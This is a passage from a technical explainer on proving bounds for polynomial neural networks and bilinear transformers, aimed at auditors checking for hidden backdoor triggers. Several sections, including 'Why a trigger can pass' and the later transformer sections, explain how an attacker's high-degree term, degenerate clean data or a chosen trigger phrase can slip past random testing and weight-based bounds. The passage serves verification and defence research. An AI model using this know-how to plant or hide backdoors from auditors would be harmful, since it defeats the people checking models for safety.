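
For example, with q = 4, an event of probability δ can contribute at most a fraction 3^d √δ of the mean square. An event that contributes half of it must have a probability of at least 1 in 324 at degree 2, and 1 in 172 million at degree 8. At degree 32, the limit is about 1 in 10^31, which excludes almost nothing. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives the rough threshold as 3^(−2d).

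### The tail bound

The average of |f|^q also limits how often |f| can be large. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. Applying this to |f|^q gives

P(|f| ≥ t‖f‖₂) ≤ ((q − 1)^(d/2) / t)^q

for every t > 0 and every q ≥ 2. Setting q = 2 gives 1/t², which is Chebyshev's inequality and holds for any random quantity with a finite mean square. Setting q = 1 + t^(2/d)/e gives a convenient formula, exp(−(d/2)(1 + t^(2/d)/e)), valid when t ≥ e^(d/2). The table uses the best q in each case.

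| Output, as a multiple of the root mean square | Degree 2 (one layer) | Degree 8 (three layers) | Degree 32 (five layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 × 10^-3 | 10^-2 | 10^-2 |
| 100 | 4 × 10^-17 | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| 1,000 | 10^-160 | 10^-6 | 10^-6 |
| 10,000 | 10^-1598 | 4 × 10^-9 | 10^-8 |

The low-degree bound improves on Chebyshev's inequality only when t is above e^d, which is about 7 at degree 2, 3,000 at degree 8 and 8 × 10^13 at degree 32. Five layers give degree 32, so for a network that deep the bound tells the auditor nothing beyond Chebyshev at any output size likely to matter.

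*Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2009) gives a similar bound, 2^(−(d/4)t^(2/d)), and uses powers of x₁ + … + xₙ to show that the growth rate t^(2/d) can't be improved. It states the bound for all t ≥ 1, for both ±1 and normally distributed inputs, but the proof requires t ≥ 2^d. The bound is false at t = 1, because a product of ±1 inputs always has absolute value 1.

Tail bounds have stricter conditions when inputs take only certain values, as pixels do. For polynomials that never square an input, *Testing noisy low-degree polynomials for sparsity* (2025) gives a bound that holds only for t ≥ (2e/λ)^(d/2), where λ is the probability of the least likely value. With 256 equally likely pixel levels, t must be at least about 1,400 at degree 2 and 4 × 10^12 at degree 8.

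### How much of the input space can look quiet

The tail bound limits how often an output is large. Carbery and Wright proved a limit on how often it is close to zero. As Tu and Boczar (2023), in *An elementary proof of anti-concentration for degree two non-negative Gaussian polynomials*, state it,

P(|f| ≤ ε · E|f|) ≤ C · d · ε^(1/d)

where E|f| is the average size of the output and C is a constant that doesn't depend on f, d or the number of inputs. The result holds for any log-concave distribution, a class that includes normal distributions and uniform ones on a ball or a box. Tu and Boczar give a simpler proof for quadratics that are never negative, which covers a single layer whose interaction matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

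The root ε^(1/d) weakens the result quickly as the degree rises. With a standard normal input, x² is below a thousandth of its average about 2.5% of the time, x⁸ 55% of the time, and x³² 99.5% of the time. Even if C were 1, the inequality would be uninformative at degree 8 unless ε were below about one in 17 million.

The same limit applies around values other than zero. *The Localization Method for High-Dimensional Inequalities* (2025) bounds the chance that an output lies within ε of any chosen number, provided the output's variance is at least 1. So a feature of low degree can't be just below its threshold on nearly every input either.

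Remez-type inequalities go further and bound the output at every point. Suppose |f| is at most M on a share λ of the volume of a convex set in n dimensions. Brudnyi and Ganzburg proved that everywhere in the set

|f| ≤ M · T_d((1 + a)/(1 − a)), where a = (1 − λ)^(1/n)

Here T_d is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree d. T₂(s) is 2s² − 1, and stacking three copies of T₂ gives T₈. With one input and λ = 99%, the factor multiplying M is 1.08 at degree 2, 2.6 at degree 8 and about 307 at degree 32. With 256 inputs, it is about 25,000 at degree 2 and about 3 × 10^18 at degree 8.

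*Norming Sets and Related Remez-type Inequalities* (2013) describes the inequality as sharp, so a better proof can't remove this growth for convex sets in general. For example, in a ball of radius 1 in 256 dimensions, 99% of the volume has |x₁| below about 0.16. There x₁² is at most 0.026, but its maximum over the whole ball is 1, which is 39 times as large. For x₁⁸ the ratio is over two million. *A dimension-free discrete Remez-type inequality on the polytorus* (2023) notes that no inequality based only on the volume of the region where the polynomial is small can avoid this dependence on dimension.

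In principle, random testing of a polynomial can therefore support a claim about every input. If 1,000 uniformly random points all give outputs of at most 1, an auditor can be confident that the same is true on at least 99% of the input volume, and the inequality then limits the output on the rest. But for a one-layer network with 256 inputs, that limit is 25,000, which is far too high to be useful, and on a ball the eigenvalues already give the exact limit.

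### From the weights to a probability

The tail bound requires the root mean square of the output, which the auditor can compute exactly from the weights for one bilinear layer without biases. The output xᵀQx has mean tr(Q) and variance 2‖Q‖², where ‖Q‖ is the Frobenius norm. Both follow from the formula behind the Gaussian metric of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues. Subtracting the mean doesn't raise the degree, so the auditor can apply the tail bound to deviations from the mean.

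The earlier feature with 256 inputs has one eigenvalue of 1 and 255 eigenvalues of −1. Its output has a mean of −254 and a standard deviation of about 22.6, so a positive output is at least 11.2 standard deviations above the mean. The tail bound proves, without running the network, that the probability of a positive output is at most 0.5%, but the true probability is below 10^-39.

The bound is loose because it uses only two numbers from the matrix. For a single layer, the auditor can usually get a tighter bound by using all the eigenvalues to compute the average of e^(s·f) exactly, then applying Markov's inequality. With the best choice of s, this method proves that the probability here is below 10^-37.

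Deeper networks have no such eigenvalues, and their second moments take more work to compute. For two layers, the second moment is an average of products of eight input entries, which can be paired in 105 ways. An auditor can group these pairings to compute it exactly for a width of 256 with around 10^12 multiplications, which takes minutes on a laptop. For three layers, there are 2,027,025 pairings. The fast Gram recursion doesn't help because it omits most of the pairings when layers are stacked. As depth grows, exact second moments become as hard to compute as a matrix permanent, since the average of x₁x₂…xₙ times a product of n weighted sums is the permanent of the matrix of their weights.

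An upper bound on the root mean square is enough, however. In a three-layer network, the last layer multiplies pairs of degree-4 polynomials a and b, and hypercontractivity gives

‖ab‖₂ ≤ 81 ‖a‖₂ ‖b‖₂

The auditor can compute the two norms on the right exactly, multiply each product's bound by the size of its weight in D, and add up the results. This ignores any cancellation between products, so the total may be far too large. If the total is still 0.001 or less, the output exceeds 10 with probability below 4 × 10^-9.

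An auditor can also bound the root mean square by sampling. At degree d, at least a fraction (9/16)/9^d of normally distributed inputs give an output of at least half the root mean square. If 1,000 random inputs all give outputs below 1 at degree 2, the auditor can be 99.9% confident that the root mean square is below 2. At degree 8, the same confidence requires about 530 million inputs, which is still feasible for a small network. The tail bound then limits how often large outputs occur, including those too rare to appear in the sample.

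### Why a trigger can pass

For the earlier hidden term 10^-8 (v·x)⁸, where v is a unit vector, a value of 1 is about 70,000 times the root mean square over normally distributed inputs. By the tail bound, the probability that the term reaches 1 on such inputs is below 10^-12, and the true probability is about 10^-23. But an attacker can choose an input with v·x = 10, which makes the term equal 1.

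Even if a random input has only a tiny probability of setting off the feature, many inputs may still do so. There are about 10^2466 greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. If all are equally likely, a probability of 10^-100 still allows about 10^2366 images that set off the feature. To prove that none does, the auditor would need a bound below about 10^-2466.

These inequalities need a distribution that spreads out in every direction, as the normal distribution does, but real clean data may not. *Smooth rigidity and Remez-type inequalities* (2020) defines the Remez constant of a set Z as the smallest K such that no polynomial of degree d is more than K times larger on the whole ball than on Z. This constant is infinite exactly when some non-zero polynomial of degree d vanishes throughout Z. If a border pixel x₃ is black in every clean image, x₃² is such a polynomial, so tests on clean images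 can't limit its coefficient even at degree 2.

A finite dataset can leave the same gap even when no pixel is always black. The house-number experiment of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used about 99,000 images for training and testing together. A quadratic in 1,024 pixels has over 520,000 coefficients, so some non-zero quadratic must equal zero on all of those images. Their network is more restricted because it first reduces each image to 128 numbers. Without biases, a quadratic in those numbers has 8,256 coefficients, fewer than the number of images.

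The data doesn't have to be exactly flat along v either. Suppose v·x is roughly normal on clean images, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. The term 10(v·x)² then has a root-mean-square value of about 0.002 on those images, but it adds 10 on a trigger image where v·x = 1. If the term is 10(v·x)⁸ instead, the root-mean-square value falls to about 10^-12, and the trigger still adds 10.

If the inputs follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, the coefficient of x₃² does affect the guarantee, but the guarantee is still about outputs on random noise.

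### Estimating rare outputs in ordinary networks

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) also tested methods for estimating such probabilities, but for networks that aren't polynomials. The methods had to estimate how often transformers with one, two and four layers would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) on random text from eight specified distributions. Wu and Hilton measured the probabilities with about four billion runs, selected tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

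Their most accurate methods use importance sampling. These methods search for inputs that produce the token, sample more often around those inputs, and reweight the results to correct for the oversampling. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the network's final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so that n samples give n² combinations. It doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. It did worse than importance sampling but better than naive sampling.

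Searching for an input that triggers a deliberate backdoor can fail. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is designed to make finding an input with a particular hash infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if one treats the output as random.

The independence assumption can also cause errors. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and find that Quadratic Logit Decomposition tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Their alternative repeatedly keeps the internal vectors closest to producing the target token, generates new ones near them and raises the threshold. It then multiplies the fractions that pass each stage to estimate the probability. When overestimates and underestimates counted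 about equally, it beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. Neither method gives a proved upper bound on the probability.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) has a broader aim, which is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. In one unfinished project, the researchers use a high-degree polynomial to approximate a network whose second layer is trained, and then work with the polynomial's coefficients. A multilinear network would not need this approximation.

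Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieve this aim for wide networks with random weights. They calculate how each layer changes the means and covariances of the network's values, along with higher-order versions of these called cumulants. In networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, they estimated how often a unit in the last hidden layer would exceed 3. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, they kept the relative error below 30% for probabilities down to about 2 in a million, where sampling does worse than guessing zero.

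Their theorems assume polynomial activation functions, so they cover random networks whose units square their inputs. These are multilinear networks with L = R. But the guarantee holds on average over random weights, for a fixed depth and a large width. The experiments use ReLU and two other standard activation functions, and the 2024 and 2026 language-model experiments use ordinary transformers, so none tests a trained multilinear network. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the methods break down as depth grows, and that even tiny trained networks are difficult.

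Weights chosen by an attacker are even harder to analyze. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* warns that if someone could deliberately obfuscate a network's weights, standard analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. It proposes watching the training process and recording structure as it forms. An auditor who receives only the finished weights can't do that, but can still use the polynomial tail bound, which holds however the weights were produced. That bound may be too loose to prove that the network has no hidden trigger.

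## What changes in a transformer: attention, normalisation and tokens

Language models are usually transformers, and a bilinear layer can replace only one part of a transformer, the feed-forward layer. A transformer first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. A stack of blocks then updates the vector at every position in the text. Each block has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the vector, known as the residual stream. Most models also rescale the vector before each step. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

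The feed-forward layer can be bilinear, and adding its output to the residual stream keeps the computation polynomial. Standard attention, normalisation and the final conversion to probabilities are not polynomial. TensorLens can still write a whole transformer, including normalisation, as a tensor, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* notes that this tensor depends on the input. It describes what the model does to one text, so an auditor can't use it to prove anything about other texts.

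### Attention as a polynomial

In standard attention, each position computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position up to its own. Softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The position receives the weighted average of the corresponding value vectors.

Bilinear attention, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use, computes two scores for each pair of positions and multiplies them. Position i receives from position j

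(qᵢ·kⱼ)(qᵢ′·kⱼ′)vⱼ

and adds up these contributions. The two queries depend linearly on the vector at i, and the two keys and the value depend linearly on the vector at j. That makes five linear factors, so the degree is 5. Two other standard ingredients leave the degree alone. The causal mask, which stops a position from looking ahead, sets some terms to zero, and rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys by fixed angles.

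Replacing softmax to get the closed form removes a limit on attention's output. A softmax output is a weighted average of the value vectors, so it stays within their range. Bilinear attention's weights can be negative and can add up to any number, so its output can fall outside that range. Doubling every input vector multiplies the output by 32.

A bilinear layer doubles the degree, so a block with both attention and a bilinear layer has degree 10, and 12 blocks have degree 10^12. Several of the earlier bounds have the degree in an exponent. At degree d, the rescaled bound on the difference between two networks includes a factor of 2^(d/2), and the tail bound for random inputs is tighter than Chebyshev's inequality only for thresholds above e^d times the root mean square.

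| Network | Degree | 2^(d/2) | e^d |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 10 | 32 | 22,000 |
| Two attention layers | 25 | 5,800 | 7 × 10^10 |
| Two blocks | 100 | 10^15 | 3 × 10^43 |
| Twelve blocks | 10^12 | 151 billion digits long | 434 billion digits long |

The number of inputs also grows, because the polynomial takes the whole text as input at once. For two attention layers of width 256 and a text of 512 tokens, the polynomial has 131,072 inputs. A dense sum-of-squares program for it would need a matrix with about 5 × 10^56 rows.

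The test for exact equality is less affected by a high degree. If the auditor draws from 10^30 values, the chance of missing a difference is at most 10^-18 even for 12 blocks. The exact outputs would have trillions of digits, but the auditor can keep only the remainders after dividing by a large random prime, which adds a tiny chance of error. The test requires a network without normalisation.

### Why normalisation is hard to avoid

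Nearly all deep transformers use normalisation. *Normalisation*, a page of CompInterp's tutorial book, explains that stacking only a few bilinear layers makes training extremely unstable, because each layer's output can grow with the square of its input's length. Batch normalisation, which divides by an average over many inputs, changes only the constant factor in this growth. Dividing each vector by its own length puts a fixed cap on the output. The page's inequality proves this cap, but not the Lipschitz continuity that the page claims. Lipschitz continuity would mean that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. But a tiny change to a vector near zero can reverse its direction, which also reverses the normalised vector.

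The usual choice in language models is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its d entries and multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

RMSNorm isn't a polynomial, because its output never exceeds a fixed size, while every non-constant polynomial grows without limit in some direction. In a comment under *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs says that one can still treat RMSNorm as a tensor network, but leaves the explanation to a forthcoming resource. An auditor can also describe RMSNorm with polynomial equations by adding a positive unknown s that satisfies s²|x|² = d. The normalised vector is then s times x, multiplied by the gains. Sum-of-squares methods can handle such equations, but every normalisation at every position adds an unknown.

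Another option is to replace normalisation with a polynomial, as researchers in encrypted computing do. *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) describes its polynomial alternatives to self-attention and LayerNorm (an older relative of RMSNorm) as the first of their kind. The whole network then has a closed form again, but a polynomial substitute can't keep every vector's length bounded.

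### The one-layer bound inside a transformer

That bounded length is useful to an auditor. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that RMSNorm, before applying its gains, moves every non-zero vector to the nearest point on a sphere of radius √d. The gains then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid with semi-axes of length √d|γᵢ|. In the common pre-norm design, as *MXNorm* (2026) describes it, an RMSNorm comes immediately before the projections in each attention and feed-forward layer. The input to every bilinear layer in such a model therefore lies on a known ellipsoid.

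Neither paper discusses certificates, but we can derive one from these two facts. Let h be the residual stream when it reaches the layer, Γ the diagonal matrix of gains, and Q the interaction matrix for the output direction that interests the auditor. The layer reads √d Γh/|h|, so without biases its output in that direction is

d · hᵀ(ΓQΓ)h / |h|²

This is at most d times the largest eigenvalue of ΓQΓ. Since the bound holds for every h, it holds for every token sequence of every length, whatever the earlier layers do. They may even contain ReLUs or softmax attention. (Programs add a small constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. This only shortens the vector, so the bound still holds unless the eigenvalue is negative, in which case the safe bound is zero.)

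For a small example, take the matrix Q with rows (1, 2) and (2, −2) again, and gains of 1 and 0.5. Then ΓQΓ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −0.5), and its largest eigenvalue is 1.5. With d = 2, the output can't exceed 3. The certificate is

1.5|h|² − hᵀ(ΓQΓ)h = 0.5(h₁ − 2h₂)²

An auditor who ignored the gains and used only the fact that neither is above 1 would get a bound of 4.

The bound grows with the width d, so it is looser in wider models. At width 768, a largest eigenvalue of 0.1 gives a bound of 76.8. To prove that a layer never writes more than 5 in a given direction, the auditor needs the largest eigenvalue to be at most 0.0065. The "not-good" feature that Pearce and colleagues found in a model of width 512 has a largest eigenvalue of 0.62. If that model uses standard RMSNorm with gains of 1, the layer's output along this feature can't exceed 317. The eigenvector with this eigenvalue contributes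 only 0.62 on average when the normalised input points in a random direction.

The bound is so much larger because it allows the whole residual stream to line up with one eigenvector. Ordinary text may never cause this. At width 768, fewer than one random direction in 10^115 has at least half its squared length along a given eigenvector. But someone who chose the weights of the earlier layers could have made a trigger phrase produce that direction, so the auditor can't dismiss the gap as an artefact.

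Information about the earlier layers would tighten the bound. Suppose the two largest eigenvalues are 0.1 and 0.01, the gains are 1, and the auditor can prove that the top eigenvector never accounts for more than a tenth of the stream's squared length. The bound then falls from 76.8 to 768 × (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 14.6. But proving that limit requires analysing the earlier layers, which brings back the problem of high degree.

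### From one layer to the next token

The auditor can add up bounds of this kind to prove that the model never ranks token a above token b. The final residual stream is the embedding plus everything the blocks add. A final RMSNorm divides all token scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The auditor therefore takes the direction that separates a's score from b's, including the final gains, and bounds how far each part can move the stream along it, by checking a finite list of vectors for the embedding and using the eigenvalue bound for each bilinear layer.

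Attention makes this sum much worse in a fully multilinear model. Bilinear attention multiplies two scores to get each weight. Two normalised vectors of width 768 can have a dot product as large as 768, so if the matrices behind the scores don't stretch or shrink vectors, each score can reach 768 and their product about 590,000. Every position in the text can have a weight that large, whereas softmax weights add up to 1 over the whole text. Scaling factors in real models reduce this gap but don't close it. This method therefore gives a far tighter certificate for a model with bilinear feed-forward layers and softmax attention than for one that also uses bilinear attention.

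Riggs's models also normalise the queries and keys, and Riggs concedes that this small part of the model isn't a tensor network. This normalisation does help with bounds, because if every query and key has length 1, no score or product of two scores exceeds 1. The sum over positions still grows with the length of the text.

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of several feed-forward layers. For a fixed choice of experts the formula is unchanged, but the router switches between formulas, much as a ReLU does. For a single position, choosing two experts out of eight gives 28 choices in each layer and about 2 × 10^17 over 12 layers. The one-layer bound avoids checking each combination. If the router's weights are positive and add up to 1, the output is a weighted average of the chosen experts' outputs, so the largest of the eight experts' bounds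 covers every choice.

The last step is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It keeps their order, so it does not affect claims about which token ranks first. But models often pick the next token at random according to these probabilities, and softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Any token can then be produced, so the auditor has to set a limit on a token's probability instead of claiming that it never appears. To keep that probability below 1%, it is enough to prove that another token always scores at least 4.6 higher. This claim depends on the final normalisation, which determines the size of the scores.

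### Inputs made of tokens

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a small language model. It has two layers of bilinear attention with eight heads each (separate copies of the attention step that run in parallel), no feed-forward layers, and a width of 256. Of its 2.9 million parameters, 2.1 million are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They trained it for five hours on about 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text.

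They saved 101 checkpoints and compared every pair. Tensor similarity revealed several stages of training with sharp transitions between them. Existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's predictions of common word sequences also kept changing through most of training, which suggests that the later stages are real. The experiment shows that the calculation works for a transformer of degree 25. It didn't include a backdoor, and it doesn't establish a limit on any of the model's outputs.

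This model has a single normalisation, just before the final scores, which keeps it close to a polynomial. The normalisation divides the whole sequence by the root mean square of the first position's vector. Because of the causal mask, this vector depends only on the first token, so an auditor can calculate every possible divisor in advance, one for each token in the vocabulary.

The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens and the model reads 512 at a time, which allows 4096^512, or about 3 × 10^1849, different inputs. The methods for balls and boxes need a continuous set, so the auditor has to choose one that contains all the tokens' embeddings. A bound proved over this larger set also holds for every text, but the proof can fail because of points that don't correspond to any text. Suppose there are only two tokens, with embeddings −1 and 1, and a feature computes 1 − x². The feature is 0 for both tokens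 but 1 at x = 0. A proof over the whole interval therefore can't show that the feature stays below 0.5, even though it does for every text.

Splitting the set by token avoids such points. Fixing the token at one position gives 4,096 cases, fixing two gives about 17 million, and fixing three gives about 69 billion. An auditor checking for a two-token trigger at a certain place in a given text can run the model on all 17 million versions. If none of them produces the attacker's output, no two-token phrase at that place is a universal trigger. Longer phrases soon have too many versions to run.

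With only one layer of bilinear attention, an auditor can compute the exact maximum score of a next token over all sequences of a given length. This follows from the formula for attention, in which the score is a sum of contributions, one from each position. Each contribution depends only on the last token, the token at that position and the distance between them. For a given last token, the auditor can therefore pick the token with the largest contribution at each position separately and add up these contributions. Repeating this for every last token gives the maximum over all sequences. For a text of 512 tokens, this takes about 8.6 billion contributions, which is manageable on one graphics card. The method also works for the margin between two tokens. It doesn't work with softmax attention, where every attention weight depends on all the tokens in the text, so the contributions can't be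 maximised separately.

This method does not work from the second layer on, because each position's vector then depends on all the tokens before it, and the worst choice at one position depends on the choices at others.

### How well these models perform

Such proofs matter more if people want to use the models. The evidence on bilinear feed-forward layers goes back to 2020, when Shazeer found that they beat ReLU layers and came close to SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues later trained bilinear versions of two standard designs, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, on web text.

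Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. Its SwiGLU layers multiply one linear map by a curved function of another, and a single parameter controls how curved the function is. At zero, the function is a straight line and the layer is bilinear. They lowered this parameter gradually over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained the model on another 280 million. The loss (the model's prediction error) ended up about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept the curved function. They tried only one schedule and expected longer training to narrow the gap. The converted model still has softmax attention, which suits the one-layer bound.

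The main evidence on bilinear attention comes from four models of about 500 million parameters that Riggs trained on web text. They cover every combination of a SwiGLU or bilinear feed-forward layer with softmax or bilinear attention. Changing the feed-forward layer made almost no difference. With both parts replaced, training took about 4% more batches to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the true effect is between 15% worse and 10% better.

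The range is wide partly because the models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters. Softmax attention also ran much faster because it has specialised software, and Riggs corrected for this by assuming equal speed per step. In smaller runs, around the size of GPT-2 small (an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 blocks), the bilinear versions did much worse. They may improve faster with size, but Riggs suspects they did worse because others had tuned the training settings for softmax models of that size.

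The compute needed for bilinear attention can grow linearly with the length of the text, rather than quadratically as in standard attention. But bilinear attention is less expressive, because the rank of its attention matrix can't exceed the square of the head dimension, a limit that softmax attention doesn't have.

Larger polynomial language models exist outside interpretability research. *Power-Softmax* (2024) reports polynomial models for encrypted computing with about 1.4 billion parameters. Their modified attention performs comparably to the original, but a polynomial designed for encryption may have too high a degree for proofs.

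*Reading Why* (November 2026) tests whether the polynomial form makes a small text model easier to explain. Replacing its bilinear layer with a standard GELU layer kept accuracy at about 77% but made the explanations worse. The word ranked most important changed the answer in 45% of test pairs in the polynomial model and 27% in the GELU version. The five lowest-ranked words changed it in 2% of pairs in the polynomial model and 11% in the GELU version. Swapping in softmax attention cut accuracy from 79% to 66%, but that version lacked its usual normalisation and its training settings weren't adjusted, so *Reading Why* draws no conclusion about softmax from this result. Better word rankings help people understand individual answers, but they don't bound the model's answers to other texts.

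### The case for small, specialised models

These models perform well but aren't yet understandable. Riggs wrote in 2026 that he couldn't interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, so he couldn't yet present such models as a safe alternative.

Riggs's case for continuing doesn't depend on matching the largest models. In *Black boxes for low stakes interpretable AI for high stakes* (May 2026), he proposes using opaque general models where mistakes do little harm or are easy to check, such as in mathematical proofs, and narrow, robust models in banks, power grids and medicine. Specialised models are much smaller (medical imaging networks, for example, have roughly 10 to 150 million parameters), so he argues that even a tenfold loss of efficiency could be acceptable for a model that people fully understand.

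Riggs also expects regulation to follow once a better option exists, and cites mammography as a precedent. The American College of Radiology introduced voluntary accreditation in 1987, but only half of providers applied and only half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992.

The argument relies on an interpretability method that nobody has developed. Riggs gives tensor networks a 40% chance of solving the full problem and says the main obstacle is conceptual, because researchers don't know how to define features, circuits or simplicity. He also concedes that constraints that make the models interpretable could reduce their efficiency. A commenter pointed out that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried similar experiments in 2022. Riggs replied that Redwood's approach, which splits networks into terms of different degrees, would also fail for tensor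 transformers because the number of terms explodes.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues object that developers have no incentive to adopt multilinear models at scale if they can't match standard ones, although the models would still be useful as test beds. A developer of a specialised medical system might accept a loss of performance that a developer of general chatbots would not, particularly if a regulator asked for proofs.

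However, a network with few parameters can still be hard to certify. The eighth-degree digit classifier that the 2022 verifier couldn't handle was tiny compared with a medical imaging network. Proofs require a much tighter restriction than specialising in one task. A developer who wants them has to keep the degree low and the set of inputs narrow, for example by using a single bilinear layer on a few hundred measurements.
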